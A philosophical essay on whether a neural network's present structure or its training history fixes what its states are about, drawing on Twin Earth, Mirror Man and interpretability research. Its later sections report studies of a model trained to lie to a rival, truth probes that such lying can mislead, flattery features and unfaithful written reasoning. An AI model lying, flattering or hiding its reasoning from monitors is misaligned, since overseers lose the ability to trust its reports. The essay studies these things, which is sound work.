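Ned Block proposed in 1986 that what the Oscars share is *conceptual role*, the part a state plays in reasoning and decisions. If people who believe P and believe Q tend to come to believe P\*Q, and people who believe P\*Q tend to believe both P and Q, it is natural to say that "\*" means "and". The Oscars draw the same conclusions from "there is water in the glass", so their words have the same role.

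Conceptual role semantics suits neural networks, because researchers can in principle calculate every effect that one activation has on the others. But it works better for "and", which exists to support inferences, than for "water". If every inference counts toward meaning, almost any new belief also changes the meaning of almost every word. A training step changes most of a language model's weights slightly, so the model's words would mean something slightly different after each batch. Since a role alone gives no truth conditions, Block left open whether conceptual role is a kind of content or only helps to determine content.

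### Two questions about Twin Earth

*The Components of Content* (Chalmers 2002) describes a narrow content that does have truth conditions. Chalmers starts by distinguishing two questions. The first is what water is if the liquid in our lakes turns out to be XYZ. The natural answer is XYZ. The second is what water would have been if our lakes, which actually contain H2O, had contained XYZ instead. If Kripke and Putnam are right, the answer is still H2O.

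The *primary intension* of a term is what it picks out in a world taken as the actual one, and so it answers questions like the one about what our lakes turn out to contain. The *secondary intension* is what the term picks out in a world taken as merely possible, once the actual reference is fixed. For "water" they look like this:

| World taken as actual | "Water" in an H2O world taken as merely possible | "Water" in an XYZ world taken as merely possible |
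|---|---|---|
| Earth, where the lakes contain H2O | **H2O** | H2O |
| Twin Earth, where the lakes contain XYZ | XYZ | **XYZ** |

Oscar1 lives in the world of the top row, and that row is his secondary intension, H2O in every world. Oscar2's is the bottom row. The primary intension is the diagonal in bold, which is the same for both. For a word like "water", the primary intension P and the actual world together settle the secondary intension S:

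S(w) = P(actual world), for every possible world w

The table also shows how people could discover a truth that couldn't have been otherwise. For an Earth speaker, "water is H2O" is true in every possible world. On the diagonal, it is true for Earth and false for Twin Earth, so nobody could have known it without doing chemistry.

In Putnam's original story both planets exist in the same universe, so a complete description of the universe wouldn't tell Oscar1 which one he is on. Chalmers therefore marks each world with an individual and a time at its "centre". To a first approximation, "water" picks out the main clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and oceans around the person at the centre. Rather than defining the word by this phrase, Chalmers appeals to what a thinker would conclude, by ideal reasoning, from a full description of the world. The description can't use words like "water",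 for which a Twin Earth story could be told.

Some words have a primary intension that refers to other people. Putnam's "elm", for example, picked out roughly whatever people around him called "elm". Two duplicates in different communities can therefore use "elm" to refer to different trees, although the word works the same way for both.

### Two libraries with the same text

Suppose each planet collects everything its inhabitants had written by 1750. Nobody yet knew the chemistry, and the planets are otherwise alike, so the two libraries match character for character. Later chemistry books would contain different formulas. An engineer on each planet then trains a network of the same design on the local library, using the same random seed and the same batch order. Each training step depends only on the current weights and the current batch, so if the two computers round numbers in the same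 way, the finished networks are identical.

Unlike Swamp LLM, both networks have a complete training history, and their training text was written by people who drank and bathed in what they called "water". If a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text, the Earth network's "water" refers to H2O and its twin's refers to XYZ. The networks would then have different secondary intensions, but they would share the same primary intensions, if they have primary intensions at all.

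Some philosophers would deny that the networks refer to either liquid. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accepts that training data links a model indirectly to the world, but points out that Putnam also expected speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as others do. It is controversial whether a language model can have such an intention. A selection theorist has a different doubt, because training rewarded both networks for predicting the same strings, and their functions differ only if it also gave some of their states the function of tracking the liquid as well as the text.

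### What a network would say water is

A network's primary intension for "water" would presumably consist of its dispositions to judge what water is, given descriptions of how the world might turn out to be. Researchers could test these by giving a model a description such as "The clear liquid that fills the lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst is XYZ, and always has been", then comparing the probabilities it assigns to "XYZ" and "H2O" as the answer to "What is water?" They could then vary the description so that, for example, the lakes contain XYZ and the taps H2O, or the liquid in the lakes is poisonous. The pattern of answers over many descriptions would be an estimate of the primary intension.

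The researchers should also ask what water would have been if the lakes had contained XYZ, given that they actually contain H2O. A model treats the two kinds of possibility differently if it answers "XYZ" to the question about how things are and "H2O" to the question about how they might have been. Any current model was probably trained on text about Twin Earth, so its answers might come from philosophy papers. A better test would use an invented substance with an invented name, or a network trained only on texts available in 1750.

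The results would be hard to interpret. A model that has only been through pre-training continues a text as its writer would, and a chemist and a child might answer differently. The model may therefore have no single primary intension for "water", only one for each kind of writer it can imitate. Chalmers's definition also concerns ideal reasoning, while the test records actual answers. If a model answers that water is the sand on the beaches, either it has an odd concept of water or it has made a mistake, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Researchers could let the model reason for longer and see which answers stay the same, but it might also keep making the same mistake.

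It is also unclear what is at the centre of a network's world. Suppose somebody sends a copy of the Earth network to Twin Earth. If the primary intension of "water" picks out the liquid around the computer, the copy's word now refers to XYZ. If it picks out whatever the writers of the training text called "water", the word still refers to H2O. Describing cases to a network in which its computer has been moved might show which reading it is disposed to accept. If it accepts the second, its present structure would determine that what its words refer to depends on its past.

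### Swampman and the vat again

Since Swampman is Davidson's intrinsic duplicate, it shares all his primary intensions. Whether its words refer to anything varies from word to word. If "water" picks out the main clear liquid in nearby lakes, Swampman's word refers to H2O as soon as it forms. Even if the liquid must always have been there, that is a requirement on the history of the lakes, not on Swampman's. But Chalmers allows that the primary intension of a name such as "Putnam" may require the person named to have the right causal link to the thinker at the centre, and nobody has such a link to a new Swampman. So Swampman can believe that it is raining but has no thoughts about Putnam, which is what many people would say about the case.

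This also lets Swampman be wrong about the key under the doormat, because its thought is false in the world centred on Swampman. We can explain the mistake without appealing to a past, provided we can say what its words for keys and mats pick out.

Chalmers discusses Vat Oscar, a brain in a vat that duplicates Oscar. When Vat Oscar considers the hypothesis that its surroundings are like Earth's, or like Twin Earth's, it reaches the same conclusions as Oscar. Chalmers uses this to answer Putnam's argument. An envatted brain can't have a thought with the wide content that we express as "I am a brain in a vat", but it can have one with the same primary intension, and that may be all a sceptic needs. It can also think "I am in a sceptical scenario", a thought whose two intensions are nearly the same.

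Like Chalmers's essay on *The Matrix*, the reply relies on words whose meaning doesn't depend on the thinker's surroundings. Someone who holds that even "cause" gets its meaning from past contact won't accept that Vat Oscar considers the same hypotheses as Oscar. For the same reason, primary intensions don't by themselves explain how a network's states come to be about anything. They specify how the reference of "water" depends on the world, but only for a network that can already understand a description of the world.

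### Mirror Man

In their 2018 book *Narrow Content*, Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue that no narrow content serves the purposes philosophers have wanted it for. In *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they concede that narrow content is easy to find. If we assign the same content to every possible thought, duplicates will share it, but it will be useless. One plausible requirement for a useful content is that, together with the circumstances of the thought, it should determine whether the thought is true.

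Meeting this requirement takes more and more detail about the circumstances. Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices and both think "I am in room 250", but only one is right. The circumstances must therefore include who is thinking. They must also include the time, because another character, Loop Lady, has an inner life that repeats endlessly, so the same thought can be true one time round and false the next. Chalmers's centred worlds already specify both the thinker and the time.

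Mirror Man is a harder case. The left half of his brain exactly mirrors the right half. A man called Kit stands on his left, and a waxwork that looks just like Kit stands on his right. Each half of the brain has a thought that he would express as "Kit is human". The thoughts play the same role in the same person at the same moment, so they must have the same narrow content, but only the thought about the man is true. Mirror Man can also be sure that the thing on his left is identical to itself, without being sure that it is identical to the thing on his right. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that a content shared by both thoughts can't explain this difference.

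Philosophers disagree about how seriously the Mirror Man case threatens internalism. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, regards it as an obstacle that every future internalist will have to face. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five ways to interpret the case and argues that internalism survives all of them. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that *Narrow Content* conflates thoughts involving words like "I" and "this" with thoughts that don't.

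In a 2018 review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's *Narrow Content*, Chalmers accepts that the book's argument works against centred worlds whose centres contain only a person and a time. He proposes adding particular thoughts or experiences to the centre, so that a thought can be about, roughly, whatever caused that very thought. Duplicates then no longer strictly share all their contents, because each has its own thoughts, but these contents still don't depend on anything outside the thinker. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call such contents "quasi-narrow" and suspect that the idea is too permissive to be interesting.

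Chalmers also argues that Mirror Man doesn't favour externalism. He imagines a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy with two Kits, and somebody outside the galaxy is observing one of them. The thinker has two matching thoughts that "Kit is being observed", and only one is true. By the same reasoning, content would have to depend on something outside the galaxy. Chalmers says the cases show that content depends on which particular things a thought involves, wherever those things are. This seems right, and his remedy lets an internalist say that contents depend on particular things inside the head.

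An engineer could easily build a mirror network from one version of the two-weight network, in which both weights ended at 0.5 because the two inputs always agreed in training. The engineer connects each input to a camera that sends 1 when it detects a person, then points one camera at Kit and the other at the waxwork. Both inputs are now 1 and affect the output equally, but only the one from Kit's camera is correct. The inputs differ in which camera they are currently connected to, so the case is evidence that content depends on more than internal structure, but not that it depends on the past.

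### The permutation problem

Putnam raised a more general difficulty for present structure in 1981. Suppose a garden has three trees, a 20-metre oak, a 12-metre birch and a 5-metre hazel. We could reinterpret "oak" to refer to the hazel, "birch" to the oak and "hazel" to the birch. We could also reinterpret "is taller than" as a contrived relation that the hazel has to the oak and the birch, and the oak has to the birch. "The oak is taller than the birch" would still be true, and so would every other sentence about the garden that was true before.

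Any language can be reinterpreted without changing the truth value of any sentence. Let π be a rearrangement of all the objects. Under the new interpretation, a name that referred to a refers to π(a), and a relation holds between π(a) and π(b) exactly when it used to hold between a and b. If only the pattern of relations among a network's states determines what they are about, nothing settles which of these interpretations is correct.

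In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman had made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that we learn from science only about the structure of the physical world. Philosophers have proposed three main kinds of constraint to rule out the unwanted interpretations.

One constraint on reference is causal, since people say "oak" when they see oaks and not when they see hazels. Putnam objected that "cause" is a word too, and that rearranging what words refer to can reinterpret it along with the rest. But the proposal is that causation itself fixes reference, whatever the word "causation" refers to. This reply is convincing, though accepting it means giving up the idea that internal structure is enough. The reply requires a history only if the causes must be past ones.

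David Lewis proposed in the 1980s that some relations are more natural than others and so are better candidates for our words to refer to. Being taller than something is a natural relation, unlike the contrived one in the garden. If "is taller than" means what we think it does, only one assignment of the three names to the trees fits what people say about their heights, because the heights are all different. Fixing the meanings of a few relations can therefore let structure determine much of what our other words refer to. But if the birch and the hazel were equally tall, we could swap their names and still fit what people say.

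The phenomenal constraint appeals to conscious experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that what an experience is like determines some of its content, and that an exact duplicate would have the same experiences. If they are right, a feeling of redness can't be about something green, and some content is internal. Their argument wouldn't show that a language model has such content unless the model is conscious.

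### Measuring what structure settles

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, measured how far the relations among a network's neurons settle what each neuron stands for. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation R as H(I|R), the average uncertainty that remains about its interpretation I for someone who knows R:

H(I|R) = −Σ p(r) Σ p(i|r) log₂ p(i|r)

With ten equally likely interpretations the ambiguity is about 3.3 bits, and with only one possible interpretation it is zero.

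The experiment used small networks that classify pictures of handwritten digits and have one output neuron for each digit. Lässig trained 1,000 of them in the ordinary way and 1,000 with *dropout*, which here meant randomly switching off 20% of the hidden neurons during training, and left another 1,000 untrained. Lässig then shuffled the output neurons and tried to identify each one's digit using only how similar its incoming weights were to those of the other nine. A program compared all 3,628,800 possible orders with the average similarity table of five networks whose labels Lässig knew.

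On ten test networks of each kind, this method identified every neuron in the dropout networks, 38% in the ordinary networks and 12% in the untrained ones. Guessing would identify 10%. By Lässig's measure, the dropout networks had no ambiguity left, and the ordinary ones had at most about 2.9 of the original 3.3 bits of ambiguity. Both kinds of trained network recognised digits about equally well.

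Lässig repeated the test on the dropout networks with fewer output neurons. With only two, the method did no better than guessing, because swapping two neurons leaves their similarity to each other unchanged. Its advantage over guessing grew steadily with the number of neurons. This matches the garden example, where different heights distinguished the trees.

The result is good evidence that relations inside a network can distinguish ten known candidates, but that is a much smaller problem than Putnam's. The method needed five already labelled networks and considered only the ten digits as interpretations. Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measures H(I|R,C), where C is the context, such as the data and the kind of answer sought, but notes that a second network could tell from the output weights whether a dropout network had learned digits or pictures of clothes, with 99.8% accuracy.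 So structure can supply some of the context, although the second network still chose between two options that the researcher had provided.

Twin Earth cases are also a problem for this view. Suppose that on another planet people write 3 for the number eight and 8 for the number three. If engineers there train a network on the same pictures and in the same way as we do, with the outputs in the same order, its weights will match those of our network. The neuron that responds to the shape 3 has the same relations to the other neurons on both planets. Structure might be enough to identify the shape, but not to determine that the neuron stands for three here and for eight there.

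Another doubt concerns the ordinary networks, which recognise digits as well as the dropout networks do. It would be strange if their outputs had much less definite meanings. Anyone could find out which neuron stands for 7 by showing the network some 7s. The similarity tables leave out this connection to the pictures, which seems at least as important to what the neuron means as its resemblance to its neighbours.

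### Models that come to resemble one another

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested that different neural networks arrive at similar structures because they are all approximating a single underlying reality. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. According to Landau and Keren, their evidence comes from comparing which inputs each model represents as similar. Suppose one model's activations for "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.8, and those for "cat" and "lorry" 0.1. Another model's activations may be quite different but have nearly the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found that this agreement grows as models become larger and more capable, even between models that process different kinds of data, such as text and images.

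Fabian Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence in 2026. Landau and Keren report that the group proved that larger models give more opportunities for agreement by chance. When the group corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared. Some agreement in local structure remained, and they conclude that models may converge on structures that are useful for particular tasks.

Landau and Keren argue that even strong agreement wouldn't settle what the models represent. The networks trained on the two planets' libraries support this argument. Those networks have identical weights and so agree perfectly, yet on an externalist view one network's "water" is about H2O and the other's is about XYZ. Models can also agree because they share an error. If most people repeat the myth about swallowed chewing gum, large models trained on what people write may all come to connect gum with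 "seven years", and their similarity tables will match more closely as a result.

Landau and Keren think a weaker version of the hypothesis can avoid these objections. On this version, models converge on a statistical description of whatever produces their data, which doesn't settle whether they represent reality. To find out what an activation represents, they suggest asking what it does in a particular task and which later parts of the network use it. They favour Nicholas Shea's account of function, on which a network's present structure can show how an activation is used, but the activation's function depends on how that use came about.

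## What inspecting a trained network can show about content

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks call their field *interpretability*. They can copy out every weight of a network and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But if content depends on history, even complete access to the network leaves open what its states are about:

1. An interpretability study examines a network's weights and activations as they are now.
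2. If content depends on history, two networks can match in all their weights and activations and still differ in content.
3. Any examination of those two networks would give the same results for both.
4. So the results can't by themselves settle what either network's states are about.

The argument doesn't make inspection useless. A palaeontologist can't watch a dinosaur eat, but flat, ridged teeth are good evidence that it ate plants, because a meat eater would probably have had different teeth. Findings inside a network can be evidence of its past in the same way. For two possible histories, H₁ and H₂, and a finding F,

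P(H₁|F) / P(H₂|F) = [P(F|H₁) / P(F|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The finding is evidence for whichever history made it more probable. Anyone who came across Swamp LLM should conclude that somebody had trained it, because random numbers are so unlikely to produce such weights. They would be wrong, but only because the story stipulates that the weights came from random numbers. With the Earth and Twin Earth networks, training on either library was certain to produce exactly the same weights, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and no inspection could show whether "water" is about H2O or XYZ.

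Training might select a state in a real model because it tracks the facts or because it tracks what people write. These two kinds of selection might leave much the same weights, or different ones. How much we can learn by inspecting the model depends on which is the case, and on what each method measures.

### What a probe finds

The simplest kind of probe is linear. To find out whether some activations carry information about cats, researchers show the network pictures with and without cats and look for weights w and a number b that make

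p = σ(w·a + b)

close to 1 for the cat pictures and close to 0 for the others. Here a is the list of activations and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also sorts new pictures correctly, the activations carry information about cats.

This is a fairly weak result. A probe fitted to the cells in a frog's eye could probably recover the time of day from the brightness, but nobody thinks the signal that makes the frog snap at flies is about the time. A probe can also do some of the computation itself. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe might recover the list of moves from Othello-GPT's activations and compute the board from the rules, even if the network kept no record of the board. A linear probe is too simple to do this, which is one reason to prefer it.

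The standard for judging errors also comes from outside the network. When a probe for Othello-GPT misclassified a square, the probe results alone couldn't show whether the network had the square wrong or the probe had misread the network. The researchers could count errors only because they knew the game. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that such knowledge is easy to get for a board game and much harder to get in realistic cases.

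### What an intervention adds

Altering the activations, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, shows whether a network uses the information. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment on the language model GPT-J, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Kevin Meng and colleagues corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer produced "Paris". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. The activations that mattered most were in certain middle layers and at the last position before the output. When the researchers tuned a middle layer to produce "Rome" instead, the model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

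This shows that the network's answers depend on the edited layer, though less consistently than the travel advice suggests. For example, the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

We naturally say that the edited model is now wrong about the tower, but the experiment doesn't show why. The edited state misrepresents the tower's location if its function is still to track where the tower is, but if the tuning gave it a new function, it is doing what the researchers selected it for. To decide between these two readings, a historical theorist has to ask how much of the earlier training still explains why the state is there.

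### Features in trained and random networks

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks activations down into parts without labels. It learns a large set of directions, or features, and rebuilds each list of activations x from a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and nearly all the z's are zero for any given token. In a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept writing about the bridge.

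Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate this feature. Those responses are mistakes if the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but not if it represents big bridges. The inputs that activate it suggest big bridges, while its effect on what the model says suggests the Golden Gate Bridge. Separating the feature from its neighbours doesn't settle which it represents, and Neander and Millikan disagree similarly about the frog's signal. Some features may not represent anything. A feature that is active whenever the model flatters someone might be part of how it flatters rather than a concept of flattery.

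*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested whether features that look meaningful show that a network has learned anything. The researchers fitted autoencoders to trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, to the same models before training, and to versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent input.

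They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described what activated each feature, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated it. A feature counted as more interpretable when these judgments were more accurate. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and the control scored close to chance. The gap was wider for the small models than for the large ones.

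A likely explanation is that much of the structure is already in the text. A random network still treats every occurrence of "bridge" alike, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. The researchers measured how many different words set off each feature. It was usually one or a few in the random networks, but features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, as we would expect of more abstract features.

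Trained and random networks have different weights, and anyone could tell them apart by asking each for a sentence. This result therefore shows that a popular score misses a detectable difference, and it doesn't illustrate the argument from identical weights. For someone who thinks training gives states their functions, that is still a serious failing, because features score about equally whether or not anything in the network has a function.

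In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders to a trained language model, but kept some parts of the autoencoders at or near random values while the rest learned. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore describe activations well in terms that the network doesn't use.

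### A direction for truth

Researchers have found directions in language models' activations that separate true statements, such as "2 + 2 = 4", from false ones, such as "The capital city of France is Rome". The same direction often works across many subjects. Models seem to use this information, since *Truth Neurons* (2025) reports that suppressing certain neurons makes them less accurate on tests of truthfulness. Speaking of a single "truth direction" is a simplification, because earlier work described in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that probes fitted to affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

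Suppose that a probe reads such a direction reliably. It might be tracking what is true, what people widely assert or what raters approve of. Simple facts can't tell these apart:

| Statement | True | Widely asserted | Raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France" | yes | yes | yes |
| "The capital city of France is Rome" | no | no | no |
| "Swallowed gum stays in the body for years" | no | yes | if they believe the myth |
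| "Your first novel is a masterpiece" | rarely | no | often |

A probe fitted only to statements like the first two could be measuring any of the three. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly this can mislead. A language model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival on every test trial. He then fitted a truth probe to the trials with the ally, where the true answer and the answer the task called for are always the same.

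Jayabahu scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a trial whose bit is 1 above a trial whose bit is 0, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On trials with the rival, the probe scored 0.006 for the true bit. A probe for the answer the task called for would have been identical, and it scored 0.994 for that answer. The low score is therefore not good evidence that the model had hidden the truth from the probe or stopped representing it. When he fitted a probe to trials with both listeners, it recovered the true bit perfectly.

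He acknowledges that the second probe had about twice as many examples and, since the prompt states the bit, may only have detected a copy of the prompt. He also notes that he tested whether the information is present, not whether the model uses it. Finally, he points out that a fixed rule decided the rewards rather than human taste, so the study is only an indirect guide to whether truth directions track what raters like.

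The ambiguity in this experiment comes from the researcher's examples, and adding better ones removes it. Better examples would not remove an ambiguity in the network's own training, as with the network whose two inputs always agreed. In that case, adding myths to the probe's examples would show how the direction responds to them, but not which response is a mistake.

Other experiments have used statements that separate some of the candidates. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that the ether transmits light, with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the claims the figure would have believed scored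 0.43 in a 70-billion-weight model after this training. That was only 0.05 higher than before, so the training changed what the model said much more than it changed the scores.

The figures also imply that the model already scored these falsehoods at about 0.38 before it learned to play any character. We would expect this if the direction partly tracks what people have often written, but the claims may score highly for some other reason. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear, or how coherent it is. *Not One Belief* (2026) suggests another possible explanation. It reports that a probe fitted to a model's first answer in a conversation, and then left unchanged, gave readings that moved with the answer the model kept after the user replied.

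### How such a direction forms

On a historical account, what the direction tracks depends on why training produced it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. In a collection of news articles, about 2.1% of the labelled claims were definitely false. The chance that two claims from one article were both false was 0.0009, about twice what it would be if false claims were scattered at random. A network that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the rest of the page slightly better.

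They tested the idea with sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a proportion ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. When there are very many possible attributes, recognising which kind of sequence it is saves the network

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second attribute. The saving is one bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small transformers trained on these sequences first memorised the facts, and only later developed a direction that separated true from false.

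This history seems to give the direction a function. But the false attributes were random, so no falsehood was common, and "true" just meant "usual for this subject". The sequences therefore can't show whether training favours truth or majority opinion.

The direction's function is also harder to assign because, in a simplified version of the network, the direction appeared even when every training sequence was true. The formula then gives a saving of zero, since there were no false sequences to recognise. On a selected-effects account, the direction would therefore be a by-product, although a probe would detect it just as well. The direction may disappear in a more flexible network, because when the researchers let the network learn where to attend, it stopped attending to the earlier fact.

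### Moving a state from one model to another

If two models arrange their activations similarly, it might be possible to take a state out of one and put it into the other. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried this with small open models by training a separate network to translate one model's activations into another's. On 20 new questions, the network found the matching activations in the second model 45–50% of the time for three pairs of models, compared with 5% by guessing.

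He then injected the translated state into the second model while it was writing. He ran 30 trials for each pair and counted a trial as a success if the resulting text was closer to the original question than to any of the other 19. To check whether the particular state mattered, he also injected the state for a wrong question. For one pair, from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, 23.3% of trials succeeded, compared with none when he injected the wrong state (p = 0.047 after correction for testing several pairs). The other two pairs showed no effect, although translation had worked equally well for them.

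Even in successful trials, the second model usually didn't answer the question. Given the state for "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle. Given the state for a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, it wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the vehicle moved between the models but the content may not have.

The positive result rests on seven trials, and he discloses that AI agents wrote and ran the code and drafted the text under his direction, so the experiment needs repeating. The conclusion also depends on what we count as the vehicle. The second model received a new pattern that a translator had produced, not the pattern from the first. A state that leads one model to the square of 9 and another to the area of a triangle might still have some of the same content in both, such as that the topic is a simple calculation.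 The experiment does show that a state's effects depend on the network that receives it. This is a problem for reading content off the pattern alone, but it supports theories that explain content by how a state is used as much as those that explain it by the state's past.

### Adding the training record

An interpretability study can examine a network's training as well as the finished network. Developers can keep the training text and save copies of the weights at intervals, and some, including Pythia's developers, have released copies from before training began. Researchers can use these to study when a direction appeared, which text it helped to predict, and whether later training strengthened it. They can also remove the direction from a saved copy's activations by replacing each activation vector a with a − (a·d)d, where d is the direction scaled to length 1. This leaves the activations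 otherwise unchanged, and any rise in the loss shows what the direction was contributing at that stage.

The useful evidence about the truth direction would be the text that follows a popular myth in the training data. If people who repeat the chewing gum myth are otherwise as accurate as everyone else, a network that scored the myth as false would predict more errors than follow, and training would push the myth towards the true side. If they also repeat many other falsehoods, training would push it towards the false side. Researchers with the training text could count how often other falsehoods follow the myth, which nobody could do by looking at the weights.

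Records can also explain why two states that look alike behave differently. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compared false facts trained into a model with false facts stated only in the prompt. Warning the model that its training had included false facts lowered the truth probe's score more for the prompted facts than for the trained ones.

Later training can also change what a probe reads. Sturgeon and colleagues studied models that gave broadly harmful answers because of further training. In the largest model, the old and new truth directions had a similarity of 0.58, where 1 would mean no change. False claims such as denials of historical atrocities had moved 0.28 towards the true end of the scale. A historical theorist might say that the state has kept its old function and now misrepresents history, or that the new training has begun to give it a different function. To decide, she would need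 to know what the new training rewarded.

Training records are also limited, because companies often keep the text private, and even a complete record may contain no case where the truth differs from common opinion.

### Reading off beliefs and goals

Chalmers describes a more ambitious aim for interpretability, *thought logging*. A thought log would list a system's attitudes as they change, such as the goal of winning a chess game and 80% confidence that moving its queen to f8 would win. A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to. The log would also have to separate kinds of attitude, since a system that expects a war is very different from one that wants it. Present methods are far from this. Autoencoders mostly find concepts rather than whole thoughts, and with probes, someone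 has to specify each thought in advance. Some models write out their reasoning in whole sentences, but those sentences don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

He considers an objection from externalism. If a state is about water only because of its connection with water, a log based on the network alone could get its contents wrong. He suggests three replies. An interpreter can use facts about the surroundings as well as the network. The log can record only narrow content. Or it can combine the two, with entries such as "the clear liquid around here" when nobody knows what the liquid is. He also lists a network's history among the computational facts that an interpreter may use.

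These replies work well for "water", because a reader of the log loses little if it says "the clear liquid around here". They help less with the truth direction, which a log could describe as either "what is so" or "what most people say". An internalist has to choose between these descriptions by looking at how the network uses the state now. That may be possible, for instance if the network relies on the state when it predicts what an expert would say but ignores it when it imitates a forum. If present use doesn't favour either description, an internalist can say that the content is indefinite, while a historical theorist can still look for an answer in the network's training.

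### Which safety questions depend on the past

Many AI safety questions are about what a model will do, such as whether it will write malware when asked in a certain way, or whether removing a feature will stop it flattering people. Networks with the same weights behave alike, so behavioural tests and interventions can answer these questions whatever the networks' internal states mean.

Lie detection seems to need more, because a liar says something she takes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) avoids this requirement by defining a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. An answer that contradicts the default, for instance during role-play, counts as a lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where the assistant agreed with the facts. A detector can pass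 this test whether it reads information about the world or about what the assistant would say. Under this definition, a model that sincerely repeated a myth would be honest, although the researchers excluded such cases.

A network's training history matters more when nobody can check its answers. Suppose a model screens thousands of new chemicals and one of its states marks some as safe. Training might have selected that state for agreeing with laboratory results, or for agreeing with raters who had only read the textbooks. The laboratory results and the raters' judgments could match for every chemical tested so far but differ for the new ones. The training record is then some of the best evidence about which chemicals the model will get wrong. An internalist can use it too, because history can help predict behaviour even if it doesn't determine content.

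On a selected-effects account, whether a wrong answer was a malfunction depends on the model's history. If a model tells a worried parent that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for years, the states behind that answer may have failed at being accurate or succeeded at pleasing raters, depending on what training selected them for. An engineer can correct the answer without knowing which, but explaining what went wrong requires the training record, because the weights could be the same in both cases.
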